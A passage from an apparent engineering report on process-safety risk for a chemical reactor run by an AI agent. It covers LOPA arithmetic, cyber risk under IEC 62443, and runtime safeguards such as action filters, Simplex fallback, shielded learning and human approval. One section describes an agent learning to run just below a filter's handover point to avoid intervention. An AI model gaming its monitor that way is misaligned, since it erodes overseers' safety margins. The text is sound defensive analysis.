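| SIS and relief valve | 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 times lower |
| Operator and relief valve | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 times higher |
| Relief valve only | 0.1 × 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 100 times higher |

The reactor would still meet its risk target without the operator, though by a factor of two instead of 20, but it would miss the target without the SIS. The relief valve can stop the vessel bursting but not the runaway reaction. Runaways would happen 100 times as often as bursts, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year with the operator and the SIS both working, so an owner who counts a runaway as an accident in itself needs a separate target for it.

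A frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ means one burst in two million years. No vessel has been observed for that long, so the figure depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently. The main exception is a common cause failure. Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* gives the standard's definition, in which a single event makes several devices fail at once. Suppose the alarm and the trip shared a temperature sensor, and it read too low in one overheating episode in 100. Those episodes alone would burst the vessel 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ times a year, which would use up the entire tolerable frequency.

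The relief valve's PFD of 0.01 also assumes that the agent has not raised the feed beyond what engineers sized the valve for. Without the valve, the other two layers leave a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the tolerable level. Checking the four numbers in the reactor calculation could take weeks, although the calculation itself takes a minute. The conference paper *LOPA* warns that the method looks simple enough for anyone to use and can give a false sense of security.

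### What the AI's authority changes

The AI agent's control of both feed and cooling affects the operator's layer of protection first, because the time between alarm and trip falls from 20 minutes if one setting is wrong to five if both are. Some companies credit a control-room response only if at least 10 to 15 minutes are available, according to *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a web page by the consultancy The Petro Solutions. Under that rule, the operator's response can be credited only when one setting is wrong.

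Companies disagree about how much to credit operators' responses to alarms. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some gave alarms no credit in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), while others allowed a risk reduction factor of up to 100. Process Improvement Institute attributes some of the refusals to the difficulty of measuring human error at a site. Its later guidance, Process Improvement Institute (2026), gives the example of a plant that draws liquid from several storage spheres and must switch away from any that runs low. The ordinary level alarm earns no credit because it is part of the cause. A separate alarm from the safety instrumented system (SIS), which leaves more than 60 minutes to respond, might earn some credit if the operator acts quickly enough.

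Even a small share of double errors matters. If a tenth of the agent's errors involve both settings, and the operator gets no credit for those, the calculation splits in two:

- single errors: 0.09 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year
- double errors: 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

The double errors contribute more than half of the total risk. An analyst who used one average response time for all errors would miss this.

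A double error also leaves the trip less time to work. Engineers call the time from the start of a deviation to the unsafe state the process safety time. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides it into the time to trip and the time left for the safety function to work. For a single error at the reactor, the process safety time is 80 minutes, 40 before the trip and 40 after. For a double error, it is 20 minutes, with at most ten left for the safety instrumented system (SIS) to stop the runaway.

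The owner can also start from the reactor's target and calculate how many dangerous errors the agent can be allowed to make. If the operator earns credit, the layers fail to prevent a burst once in every 200,000 dangerous errors, so the reactor meets its target with up to two such errors a year. If the operator earns none, the limit is one error every five years. The owner can set this limit as a specific requirement for the supplier instead of relying on a general promise of reliability.

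An AI agent might also reduce the number of dangerous episodes. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated plant with a reactor, a distillation column and 11 independent safety functions that the agents could not bypass. The agents had to respond to faults such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. Without the agents, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. When each action was checked before the plant carried it out, agents based on any of three of the four language models reduced that number to between five and eight.

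The fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no check on its actions, seven when fixed rules checked them, and 15 when a language model judged them, which was still slightly better than having no agent. Plant stops are only a rough guide to how often the SIS would have to act, because Vyas and Mercangöz also counted runs in which the simulation failed. The experiment also started each scenario with a fault, so it measured how well the agents recovered from faults, not how often they would cause them. The reactor's calculation needs both figures. In four scenarios involving lost condenser cooling, the researchers found no single action available to the agents that would have saved production, so the safety functions would have had to act even if the agents had chosen perfectly.

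### The limit on claims for ordinary control

The reactor's initiating frequency of 0.1 a year is an industry convention, not a measurement of the agent. It comes from clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511. Under the 2003 edition, engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a basic process control system unless the system itself conforms to the standard, and the 2016 edition keeps that limit. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the limit comes to 0.088 failures, or one in about 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year.

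Ed Marszal, who has contributed to the American committee on the standard since 1994, explains the clause in a podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis. He thinks the figure is pessimistic about hardware, since it implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten failures a year. But plants often change ordinary control loops without the formal review that safety equipment gets, and people make mistakes in those changes. The figure is also the boundary of SIL 1 for continuous functions, so an owner who claims a lower failure rate is in effect claiming to have a SIL 1 controller, and has to design, test and maintain it as one.

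An AI controller should not get the 0.1 automatically. The clause limits how low a failure rate an engineer may claim, and a particular controller may fail more often than that. Engineers have used PID loops for decades in thousands of plants, so a generic figure for them has some basis. A post on Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a forum for control engineers, advises that a claimed rate should rest on experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data. The ENEOS column had run under AI control for about four years by 2026, but it is not an exothermic reactor. An owner would also need decades of records to demonstrate a rate of one failure in ten years by counting failures alone.

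A more serious difficulty is that many of an AI controller's failures will be systematic. Suppose that every second summer the river that supplies the cooling water gets warmer than anything in the agent's training data, and the agent gets both settings wrong each time. The initiating frequency is then 0.5 a year, even if no component breaks. With no credit for the operator, the vessel bursts 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, which is two and a half times the tolerable frequency. Even this estimate is too low, because warm water also weakens the cooling that the SIS relies on.

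The agent's errors add to the existing failures, because the sensors, loops and valves that carry out its commands can still fail as they did before. The analysis therefore needs a separate row for the agent, and the owner should compare the total of all the rows with the tolerable frequency. Until there is good evidence for a lower figure, the owner could assume that the agent makes one dangerous error a year. That gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year if the operator earns credit, which is acceptable, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ if not, which is too many. Claiming an error rate below the limit looks unrealistic for now, since a learned model would have to be designed to SIL 1 even though nobody specified in advance how it should respond to each situation.

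The agent corrects many upsets that it did not cause, but an owner cannot count it as a protection layer against an upset that it started. IEC 61511 caps the credit for ordinary control at a risk reduction factor of 10, and another episode of the Kenexis podcast covers the independence that a protection layer must have. If the agent runs in the same field controller as the alarm, as Yokogawa's newest release may allow, a fault in that controller could also remove the operator's warning.

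### Assessing security risk under IEC 62443-3-2

Security teams also need to combine likelihood with consequence. The standard for this is IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the series used to set a target security level (SL) for each zone and conduit. ISA (2020) warns in its introduction to the American edition that "there is no simple recipe" for securing a control system.

ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2* describes a two-round assessment. In the initial round, the team assumes that an attack will happen and looks for the worst result. At the reactor, somebody who took over the agent's server could send two bad setpoints, and somebody who also reached the SIS could burst the vessel, so both zones go forward to a detailed assessment. In that round, the team lists threats and vulnerabilities, estimates how likely each attack is, and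 accounts for existing defences. It then compares the remaining risk with what the owner will tolerate.

The standard leaves the choice of method largely to the owner, as the security company Dragos notes in *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*. ISA's table of contents lists the standard's sample likelihood scale and risk matrix only as an informative (non-binding) annex. An owner can therefore comply with the standard and still have no good basis for the likelihood figures.

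### Why attacks do not fit the calculation

Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out by studying similar valves, but a deliberate attack has no comparable rate. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, points out that targeted attacks don't happen at random and that the risk can change as soon as someone discovers a new vulnerability. An attacker can also wait for the hottest day of the year, when a reactor has the least spare cooling capacity.

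Records of past attacks don't help much in estimating the risk of a serious accident. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance notes that a control engineer may be dealing with a leak that the owner tolerates once in 10,000 years, while IT staff see hundreds of thousands of attempted intrusions every year. Almost all of those attempts have nothing to do with bursting a vessel, and the industry has no well-maintained database for working out how many do.

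Attacks also break the assumption of independence. In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) observe that plants keep the sensors, processors and valves of the SIS separate from ordinary control, but often join the two systems with a data link. An intruder in the control system may be able to reach the SIS through that link. The chance that both systems fail is then higher than the product of their separate chances of failing.

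Tantawy and colleagues calculated how possible cyberattacks change the risk reduction required for a tank reactor that could overflow, using an industrial control testbed at Qatar University. Ordinary LOPA required a trip with a risk reduction factor of 113. They then assumed a 0.3% chance that a direct attack on the SIS would succeed and a 4.3% chance that an intruder in the control system could get from there to the SIS, which raised the required factor to 500. Both factors fall within SIL 2, so an engineer who recorded only the SIL would not see the difference.

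Reliability and security can also conflict. In the same example, a redesigned trip system protected the data link better but raised the chance of a successful direct attack from 0.3% to 0.4%. The required factor rose to 643, but the design achieved only 600. In the researchers' model, once the chance of a successful direct attack passes about 0.7%, no trip system can be reliable enough, because better valves don't keep an attacker out. The researchers based the attack probabilities partly on their own penetration tests and present them as illustrations, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact numbers.

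The example reactor shows the same effect. If an intruder can set the feed and cooling, silence the alarm and disable the trip, only the relief valve is left, and one such attack in 100 bursts the vessel. To stay within 10⁻⁵ a year, the owner would need these attacks to succeed no more than once in 1,000 years. If the intruder cannot reach the SIS, one attack in 20,000 bursts the vessel, and the owner could tolerate a successful attack every five years. Nobody can show that either frequency is realistic, but whatever the frequency, isolating the SIS makes a successful attack 200 times less likely to burst the vessel.

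### Scoring the likelihood of an attack

One response is to estimate the likelihood anyway, as a score instead of a frequency. In a 2015 draft of IEC 62443-3-2, the assessment team scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get a risk R. The target security level was then R/4 − 1/4, rounded down, with a maximum of 4. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) criticizes this formula.

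A burst vessel has an impact of 5. For that impact, the formula gives SL 1 if the team thinks an attack is "remote" (1), SL 2 if "unlikely" (2), SL 3 if "possible" (3), and SL 4 if "likely" (4). So for the worst accidents, the security level equals the team's guess about likelihood.

Braband objects that the scores only rank events. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. In such methods, two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000. The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again. Scores are still useful for deciding which problems to look at first, as long as nobody treats them as probabilities.

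### Assuming that the attack succeeds

Some security experts would set every likelihood to one and rank risks by consequence alone. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* sets out the most developed version of this approach. It starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a network "can and will" get in.

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) sets out the method's four phases. In the first, the team decides which events would be catastrophic for the organisation. It assumes the attacker has every password, full physical access, expert knowledge of the process and ample resources, then scores each event on criteria such as safety, duration and cost. In the second phase, the team maps the systems that each catastrophic event depends on. In the third, it works out what an attacker would need to know and do to cause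 the event. In the fourth, it looks for an engineering change that makes the physical damage impossible, and turns to detection and other defences only if there isn't one.

The team might replace the reactor's feed pipe with one too narrow to carry a dangerous flow, or add a temperature switch that shuts off the feed and has no software or network connection. Unlike a better password, either change would also protect the reactor from the agent's own mistakes.

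Marszal's security PHA review, described in the Kenexis podcast, uses a similar idea. The team goes through its existing HAZOP and asks, for each scenario, whether an attacker could cause the initiating event and defeat every safeguard. If so, the team adds a safeguard that cannot be hacked or sets a security level to match the consequences, perhaps SL 2 for a minor injury and SL 3 or 4 for several deaths. If at least one existing safeguard cannot be hacked, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, the team can set the scenario aside.

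That last step would understate the risk at the reactor. It would remove the burst vessel from the list because the relief valve is the one layer that an intruder cannot reach. Yet the valve alone leaves a one in 100 chance of a burst, and an intruder who knows the plant could create conditions that the valve is too small to handle. Before taking that step, the team should check that the valve is large enough for the worst pair of settings that anyone could send.

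Working from consequences also has a drawback. If analysts assume that every attack succeeds, they get the same result for a strong defence and a weak one, and the owner cannot work out how much to spend on either. An ALARP argument has the same problem, because the harm that a precaution prevents depends on how often the attack would happen. Freeman and colleagues avoid most of this problem by applying the method only to the few events that an organisation could not survive or easily recover from.

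### Making security a condition of the safety argument

A third approach leaves attacks out of the calculation and makes their absence a condition of the safety claim. The owner would claim that the trip fails no more than one time in 200, provided that nobody can write to the SIS without permission. Security staff then have to show that this condition holds. Braband proposes this approach for railways, where the technical safety report would refer to separate security work for protection against intruders.

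Safety engineers keep their failure rates under this arrangement, and security staff don't have to invent any. When someone finds a vulnerability in the SIS, everyone can see which claim it affects. But the owner never gets a total risk. The figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year covers accidents in a plant that nobody has attacked, and a manager who reads it in a summary could easily forget that condition.

For the reactor, it is probably best to use the consequence-driven method to find engineering changes, and to state the remaining security needs as conditions. An attack frequency in the LOPA table would look as reliable as the valve's failure rate, but much less evidence would support it.

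### Why a SIL does not convert into an SL

Although both scales run from 1 to 4, they rate different things.

| | Safety integrity level (SIL) | Security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One safety function, such as the trip at 100 °C | A zone or conduit, such as the agent's server |
| Measures | How rarely the function fails when the plant needs it | How capable an attacker the zone can withstand |
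| Form | One band of failure probabilities | Up to seven ratings, one for each foundational requirement |
| Can become out of date through | Wear, missed tests or changed equipment | A new vulnerability or a better-equipped attacker |

To turn an SL into a failure probability, an engineer would need to know how often attackers of each type will try and how often they will succeed. The SL includes neither number. There may also be no single SL to convert, since a zone can have a different level for each of the seven requirements, which Braband notes makes 16,384 combinations. Deriving an SL from a SIL is no easier, because the reactor's trip could meet SIL 2 with excellent valves even if every contractor knew its password.

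The scales overlap at the bottom. SL 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, which safety engineers have to consider anyway. Braband compared the 41 system requirements for SL 1 with railway safety practice and found that safety standards directly covered more than half and good practice usually covered another quarter. Most of the rest concerned keeping the system available or tracing who had done what. Braband therefore suggests that every safety-related system should meet SL 1 as a minimum, but this does not give a way to convert one scale to the other.

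Some equipment needs a rating on both scales. A gateway that lets only safe setpoints reach the reactor is a security control, but the plant also relies on it to prevent an accident. Another engineer asked Ladkin whether such a gateway needs the same assurance as the safety function it serves. Ladkin said that it does and called the matter "another can of worms".

The draft European machinery standard EN 50742 links the scales in a more limited way. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes its "safety-related security levels", which depend on what could happen if someone corrupted a safety function. The lowest level requires no specific security measures, because the function is isolated or a fault in it could not hurt anyone. Engineers would use the possible harm to decide how much security a function needs, but the resulting level would not measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

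## Limiting what the AI can do to the plant

The example reactor meets its risk target if the agent makes no more than two dangerous errors a year, or one every five years if the operator's response doesn't qualify for credit. The owner can try to stay within the limit by making the agent err less often or by arranging the plant so that the agent's errors do less harm.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, recommend starting with the plant. They argue that to trust an AI with safety, engineers need to understand or control its inner workings, because tests alone are not enough. This requirement rules out many of the most capable models or forces engineers to restrict what the models learn, so the owner loses part of the improvement that justified using AI.

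Their example is a car that uses AI for adaptive cruise control. A mistake by the AI need not be dangerous, because a separate collision avoidance function can still brake, and engineers can build that function from radar and simple rules. They also suggest keeping the car in its lane with a cable buried in the road. The drawback of their approach is that the conventional safeguard has to exist, and few roads have such a cable. Most hazardous chemical plants already have a conventional safeguard, the trip.

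Winther and Fredriksen understate the risk when they claim that adding AI is mainly a reliability problem if an independent safety function is in place. The reactor's trip fails on one demand in 200, so an agent that needs it ten times as often causes ten times as many failures to trip, even though the trip itself is unchanged. Their own design reduces this problem by handing control back to conventional software before the trip has to act.

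### Where the standards place an AI controller

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. It offers only guidance, and Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* notes that organisations cannot be certified against it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives an example scheme with six usage levels.

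| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A model decides when to trip |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the trip's sensor for drift |
| B1 | Helps only with development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A model generates the trip logic |
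| B2 | Helps only with development, and the function cannot decide automatically | A model helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | The agent's errors change how often the trip has to act |
| D | Has no effect on a safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model forecasts energy prices and has no connection to the controls |

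The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and Class III had no known adequate methods when the report came out in January 2024. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, Ladkin (2024) also says that how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications is an open question.

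The reactor's agent belongs at Level C, because the report's example of that level is an AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. If the agent is also Class III, the scheme offers no way to justify it. But at Level D, existing risk-reduction methods are enough for all three classes, so a supplier has a strong incentive to claim that level.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how a system can be classed as Level D. Its model helps operators understand how a leak is spreading, while an independent emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic. The separation is sound, but if operators act on the forecasts, a wrong one could change how often the shutdown system has to act. That indirect effect would arguably make the system Level C.

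The level also determines whether an AI may keep learning while it runs. TR 5469 allows this only at Level D. Winther and Fredriksen would allow it more widely, because their safeguards treat the AI as a black box and should work whatever it learns. That reasoning holds for the safeguards, but if the agent changes every day, they may be needed more or less often, so the stricter rule seems wiser for the reactor.

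### What IEC 61508 advises against

The first edition of the basic functional safety standard, IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997), lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" among techniques for designing safety software. It makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and marks the technique "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Some engineers read the standard more broadly, as advising against AI in general. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, for example, interprets part 3 as not recommending AI at any level above SIL 1.

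The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), an adoption of part 7, describes the entry's technique as using AI to forecast and correct faults and to support maintenance and supervisory actions. The entry cites two works from the 1980s, one of them a textbook on expert systems, which reason from rules.

The entry would apply to a model inside the reactor's SIL 2 trip that estimated a failed sensor's reading so that the trip could keep working. It was not written for an agent that sends setpoints to the basic process control system. Engineers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they record their reasons and the safety assessor agrees.

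The same 1997 table recommends a "safety bag" at SIL 2 and above. This is a separate computer, built to a different specification, that monitors the main one and only has to ensure "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". The safety bag must meet the appropriate SIL. Most of the mechanisms that follow are versions of this idea, ordered from those that work most closely with the AI to those most independent of it.

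### Limits on setpoints

The simplest protection is to limit the setpoints that the basic process control system will accept. At the reactor, these limits could cap the feed and set a minimum for the cooling. Because high feed and low cooling together are worse than either alone, the limits should also require enough cooling for the current feed. They should run outside the agent's software so that a fault in that software can't remove them.

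A speed limit caps how much a setpoint may change each minute. Suppose the agent needs ten minutes to move both settings from correct to fully wrong, and the heating rate rises steadily from zero to 2 °C a minute over that time. The reactor reaches the alarm temperature after ten minutes instead of five, and the trip temperature after fifteen instead of ten. The operator gains five minutes before the alarm but still has only five between the alarm and the trip.

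A speed limit also slows down good decisions. If the water pump weakens and the agent needs to cut the feed, a ten-minute wait could cause the trip that the limit was meant to prevent. Engineers can let the agent cut feed or add cooling quickly and limit only the opposite changes. Even then, they have to check for overcooling, because unreacted feed can build up in a cold reactor and react all at once when it warms.

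Fixed limits must be safe in the worst conditions, so they are stricter than necessary in most others. A minimum cooling flow set for a river at 30 °C wastes water when the river is at 10 °C. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself", in which case the AI adds no benefit over the limiter alone.

### An action filter for the reactor

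An action filter checks each command against the current state of the plant before passing it on. It might let the agent reduce the reactor's cooling at 80 °C but refuse the same reduction at 88 °C. Refusing new commands does not cool a reactor whose settings are already wrong, so this filter must also be able to take control from the agent and give it to an ordinary controller.

Suppose that this fallback needs three minutes to restore cooling, during which the reactor keeps heating at up to 2 °C a minute. To keep the temperature from passing the 90 °C alarm point, the filter has to act at

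handover temperature = limit − worst heating rate × time the fallback needs = 90 − 2 × 3 = 84 °C

With both settings wrong, the agent loses control two minutes after its mistake. The temperature just reaches 90 °C in the worst case, so engineers who want to stay below the alarm need extra margin.

They need more if the filter reads the temperature only once a minute, when the agent sends its setpoints. A reading of 83.9 °C would not trigger a handover, and by the next reading the reactor would be at 85.9 °C. Allowing for that minute lowers the handover point to 82 °C, and allowing for a sensor error of 1 °C lowers it to 81 °C. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C, so ordinary fluctuations would repeatedly trigger handovers. Reading the temperature every few seconds would cheaply recover most of the two degrees lost to the one-minute interval.

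A filter that measured the current heating rate could safely wait longer before intervening only if it also blocked commands that would speed up the heating. At 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor gains only 1.5 °C in three minutes, so the filter would wait until 88.5 °C. But if the agent got its other setting wrong just before then, the reactor would gain 6 °C and peak at 94.5 °C.

Control theorists generalise this calculation with barrier functions, which define a set of plant states from which a given range of control actions can still keep the plant within its limits. In the simplified reactor, the set is every temperature up to 84 °C. In a real reactor, the set would also depend on feed purity, pressure and cooling-water temperature. The calculation comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the equations describe the plant accurately.

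### How the filter fails

The following cases start with the handover point at 84 °C and both settings wrong. They assume that heating continues at a constant rate until the fallback restores cooling.

| Problem | True temperature at handover | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 °C | The reactor peaks at 90 °C |
| The worst heating rate is really 3 °C a minute | 84 °C | It peaks at 93 °C, above the alarm |
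| The worst heating rate is really 6 °C a minute | 84 °C | It reaches the trip in less than three minutes |
| The fallback needs eight minutes | 84 °C | It reaches the trip just as cooling returns |
| The sensor reads 5 °C too low | 89 °C | It peaks at 95 °C |
| The sensor is stuck at 80 °C | No handover | It reaches the trip ten minutes after the agent's mistake |

The engineers' estimate of the heating rate could be wrong because a new feed is more reactive, or because they tested the two settings separately and added the results. They would then expect 1 °C a minute and set the handover at 87 °C, but the reactor would peak at 93 °C, so the filter would miss its target despite working as designed.

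A faulty sensor is worse if the agent and the filter share it. If the sensor reads 5 °C too low, an agent trying to hold the reactor at 80 °C actually holds it at 85 °C. This is above the handover point, but the filter cannot detect it. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it sounds only when the reactor is 5 °C above the alarm setting. One remedy is to give the filter its own sensor. Another is to estimate the reactor's heat from the flow and warming of the cooling water, and compare the estimate with the temperature reading. TR 5469 calls this kind of comparison with a mathematical model "analytical redundancy".

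The filter can also check whether the agent is in conditions it was trained for. If the simulator's cooling water never exceeded 25 °C, the filter could take control from the agent whenever the river was warmer than that, even with the reactor still at 80 °C. This check is easy for one measurement, but with 20, each reading may be within its usual range while the combination is new. TR 5469 notes that simple boundaries are unlikely to reveal such gaps in the training data.

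Another AI model could look for unusual combinations, but engineers would then have to justify trusting that model too. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, the weakest agent did better under fixed rules than under a language-model judge. A result from one small model is too little evidence to rule out AI judges, but it gives the reactor's owner no reason to prefer one.

### Training the agent to respect limits

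A safety limit can also form part of the agent's training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer looks for a way of acting that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where E means the expected, or average, value. At the reactor, the cost could be one for each minute above 90 °C, with d set at 60 minutes a year. The agent could satisfy this constraint with sixty brief excursions or with one that lasted an hour. The constraint is also an average over the simulated conditions, so it does not promise anything about a particular hot day.

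Shielded reinforcement learning filters the agent's actions during training, operation or both. The shield blocks any action that its model of the plant classes as unsafe, however much reward the agent expects from it. If the model is right and a safe action is always available, the agent never breaks the safety limits the shield enforces. But if the model underestimates how fast a reactor heats up, for example, the shield can allow an action that overheats it.

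In the sepsis model that Habli and colleagues describe, a training penalty made large dose changes much rarer but did not eliminate them. A shield could have blocked the rest, but some of them may have been right, since clinicians sometimes make large changes too. The reactor's owner would want a penalty to make the agent propose risky actions less often, as well as a shield to control what happens when it does, because an agent that constantly tests the shield depends on it too much.

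If the agent trains with the filter switched on and nothing penalises handovers, it may learn to run at 83.9 °C, where production is higher and the filter does not intervene. An agent trained without the filter might have learned to stay further from the limit. The developer should therefore penalise each handover during training, and the owner should ask how many there were.

### Simplex and the fallback controller

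Engineers call the reactor's arrangement a Simplex architecture. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler one that engineers can verify, and decision logic that chooses between them. Runtime assurance is the broader term for checking or overriding an unverified controller while it runs. ASTM, an American standards body, has published a standard practice for using runtime assurance in aircraft.

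In Winther and Fredriksen's version, the monitor watches the plant's state rather than the AI's individual commands. This leaves the AI as much freedom as possible, because the monitor intervenes only when the plant nears a limit. A filter that rejected any command an experienced operator would not give might have blocked some of the AI's unfamiliar valve moves at Yokkaichi. Watching the state avoids this problem but leaves less time to recover, so it suits slow processes better than fast ones.

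Where a plant has no separate safety function, the safety case requires evidence that the monitor will transfer control in time, that the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make it fail. Where a plant has an independent trip, the essential safety claim is that the new equipment cannot interfere with the trip.

The old controller's ability to restore cooling needs the most attention. It may have run the reactor well for years, but always from close to 80 °C. Now it takes over only when the reactor is at 84 °C and heating quickly, which it may never have handled. Its past record doesn't show that it can restore cooling in three minutes, so engineers have to test it from those conditions.

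A PID controller can also open or close a valve much too far when it takes over from the agent. This can happen if the controller keeps adding up the gap between setpoint and measurement while the agent is in charge, because even a half-degree gap that lasts all day can add up to a large correction. Engineers normally prevent this by making the idle controller follow the agent's current output, so that it starts from that value when it takes over.

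On the ENEOS column, the fallback was a person, not an automatic controller. The lack of an automatic fallback will be a common difficulty, since owners gain most from AI on the loops that ordinary control handles badly. The reactor's owner could use a fallback that only cuts the feed and keeps the vessel cool, without trying to make good product. Engineers can verify such a fallback more easily, but the plant then loses some production at each handover.

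Someone also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If the filter returns control as soon as the temperature drops below 84 °C, an agent that still misunderstands the plant's state may repeat its mistake. The reactor's temperature could then swing between about 80 °C and 90 °C all day without passing the alarm point. It would be better to return control only after the reactor has been steady for a while, and to require a person's approval after the second handover in a shift. The owner should investigate each handover as a near miss, even if production was normal.

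### The trip and the relief valve

The SIS does not depend on the agent or on the filter's calculation, though it still needs the water supply and a reactor that heats slowly enough for the trip to work. If the filter works, the SIS rarely has to act. This lowers the accident rate but leaves few real trips to show that the SIS works, so the owner has to rely on scheduled tests. Each unnecessary trip interrupts production and requires a restart, which can be more dangerous than steady running. An owner who gets tired of trips may want to raise the limit from 100 °C to 105 °C, which would also improve the agent's efficiency figures. Raising the limit should require the same justification as it would without AI.

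The relief valve is the most independent of these safeguards, but engineers sized it for a maximum feed rate. If that maximum is enforced only by a software limit, the least independent safeguard, then the valve's protection depends on the software. A narrower feed pipe would physically prevent the feed rate from exceeding the maximum. It also fits the order of preference that ISO/IEC attributes to IEC 61508. Like the Ministry of Defence's order, this puts design changes ahead of reliance on people.

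### Human approval

A person who approves the agent's commands could catch mistakes that no filter was designed to catch. At the reactor, however, approving every setpoint at 15 seconds each would take 12 hours a day, and 15 seconds is barely enough to compare a setpoint with the temperature trend. If the agent sends one dangerous pair of setpoints a year, the approver would have to find it among about 525,600 pairs, and would be unlikely to keep checking carefully for more than a few months.

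The owner can require approval only for unusual commands, such as a large cut in cooling. This keeps requests manageable, but the agent has to wait for an answer. If it has to raise cooling in an emergency, waiting may do more harm than the check prevents. Approval makes most sense for changes that move the plant closer to a limit and can wait, such as a higher production target. As with the speed limit, moves towards safety should go through at once.

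An operator who supervises the AI without approving its actions has to notice a problem and intervene. After a double error at the reactor, the time between the alarm and the trip may be too short for that response to count as a safeguard in the safety case. With the filter, a worst-case error that the fallback handles never passes the alarm point. The operator then has to handle only the cases in which the filter or the fallback has failed, which are probably the hardest to diagnose.

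Little measured evidence exists on how well people notice trouble in plants with AI controllers. A survey of industrial security staff by the SANS Institute, which sells security training, gives a rough comparison. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that human operators noticed 20% of the incidents in the survey, while dedicated monitoring tools for control systems found 38%. Those were cyber incidents, which can leave the process looking normal, so operators may notice a reactor that is visibly heating up more often.

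### Running the plant by hand

In the same survey, only 15% of 696 practitioners said their critical processes were fully capable of producing safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central control. Another 34% said partially capable, and 40% did not know, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. The "don't know" answers may be the most worrying result, because a plant that had practised manual operation would have some idea.

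Security executives were more optimistic in a separate survey. All who answered expected production to continue if their company's office systems were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The contrast suggests overconfidence but can't measure it, because the executives answered a different question and, as Hinton notes, SANS does not give the size of their smaller sample.

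The 15% figure comes from a question about losing the whole central control system, so it doesn't estimate how many plants could manage without their AI. If the agent stopped, the reactor would keep its ordinary loops, screens and alarms, which is a much easier fallback. The figure is more relevant to plants like the ENEOS column, where people have to take over from the AI, and to a cyberattack that disables the agent and the DCS together.

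An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Having a plan is much easier than running a plant by hand for two days, so the two figures don't show that ability has declined, but they suggest that an auditor should ask for a demonstration as well as the plan.

Plants also depend on a few experienced people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. An AI controller can make this worse, because newer operators may never learn to control the reactor themselves. The owner could switch the agent off for one shift a month and have every operator run the reactor without it, though this would use some extra steam. Operators should also practise taking over at 84 °C with both flows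 wrong, preferably on a simulator.

Zorz reports that plant managers and frontline operators must attend only 58% of the leaders' control-system exercises, while office IT security staff must attend 83%. For the reactor, the night-shift operator should probably have priority for these exercises.

### Protection against attackers, and its price

Several of these safeguards also work as security controls. A setpoint limit or filter checks commands regardless of the intention behind them, so it restricts the agent just as much when an intruder has taken it over.

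| Safeguard | Also a security control? | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint limits | Yes, if an intruder on the agent's server cannot change them | The agent cannot use extreme settings on days when they would be safe |
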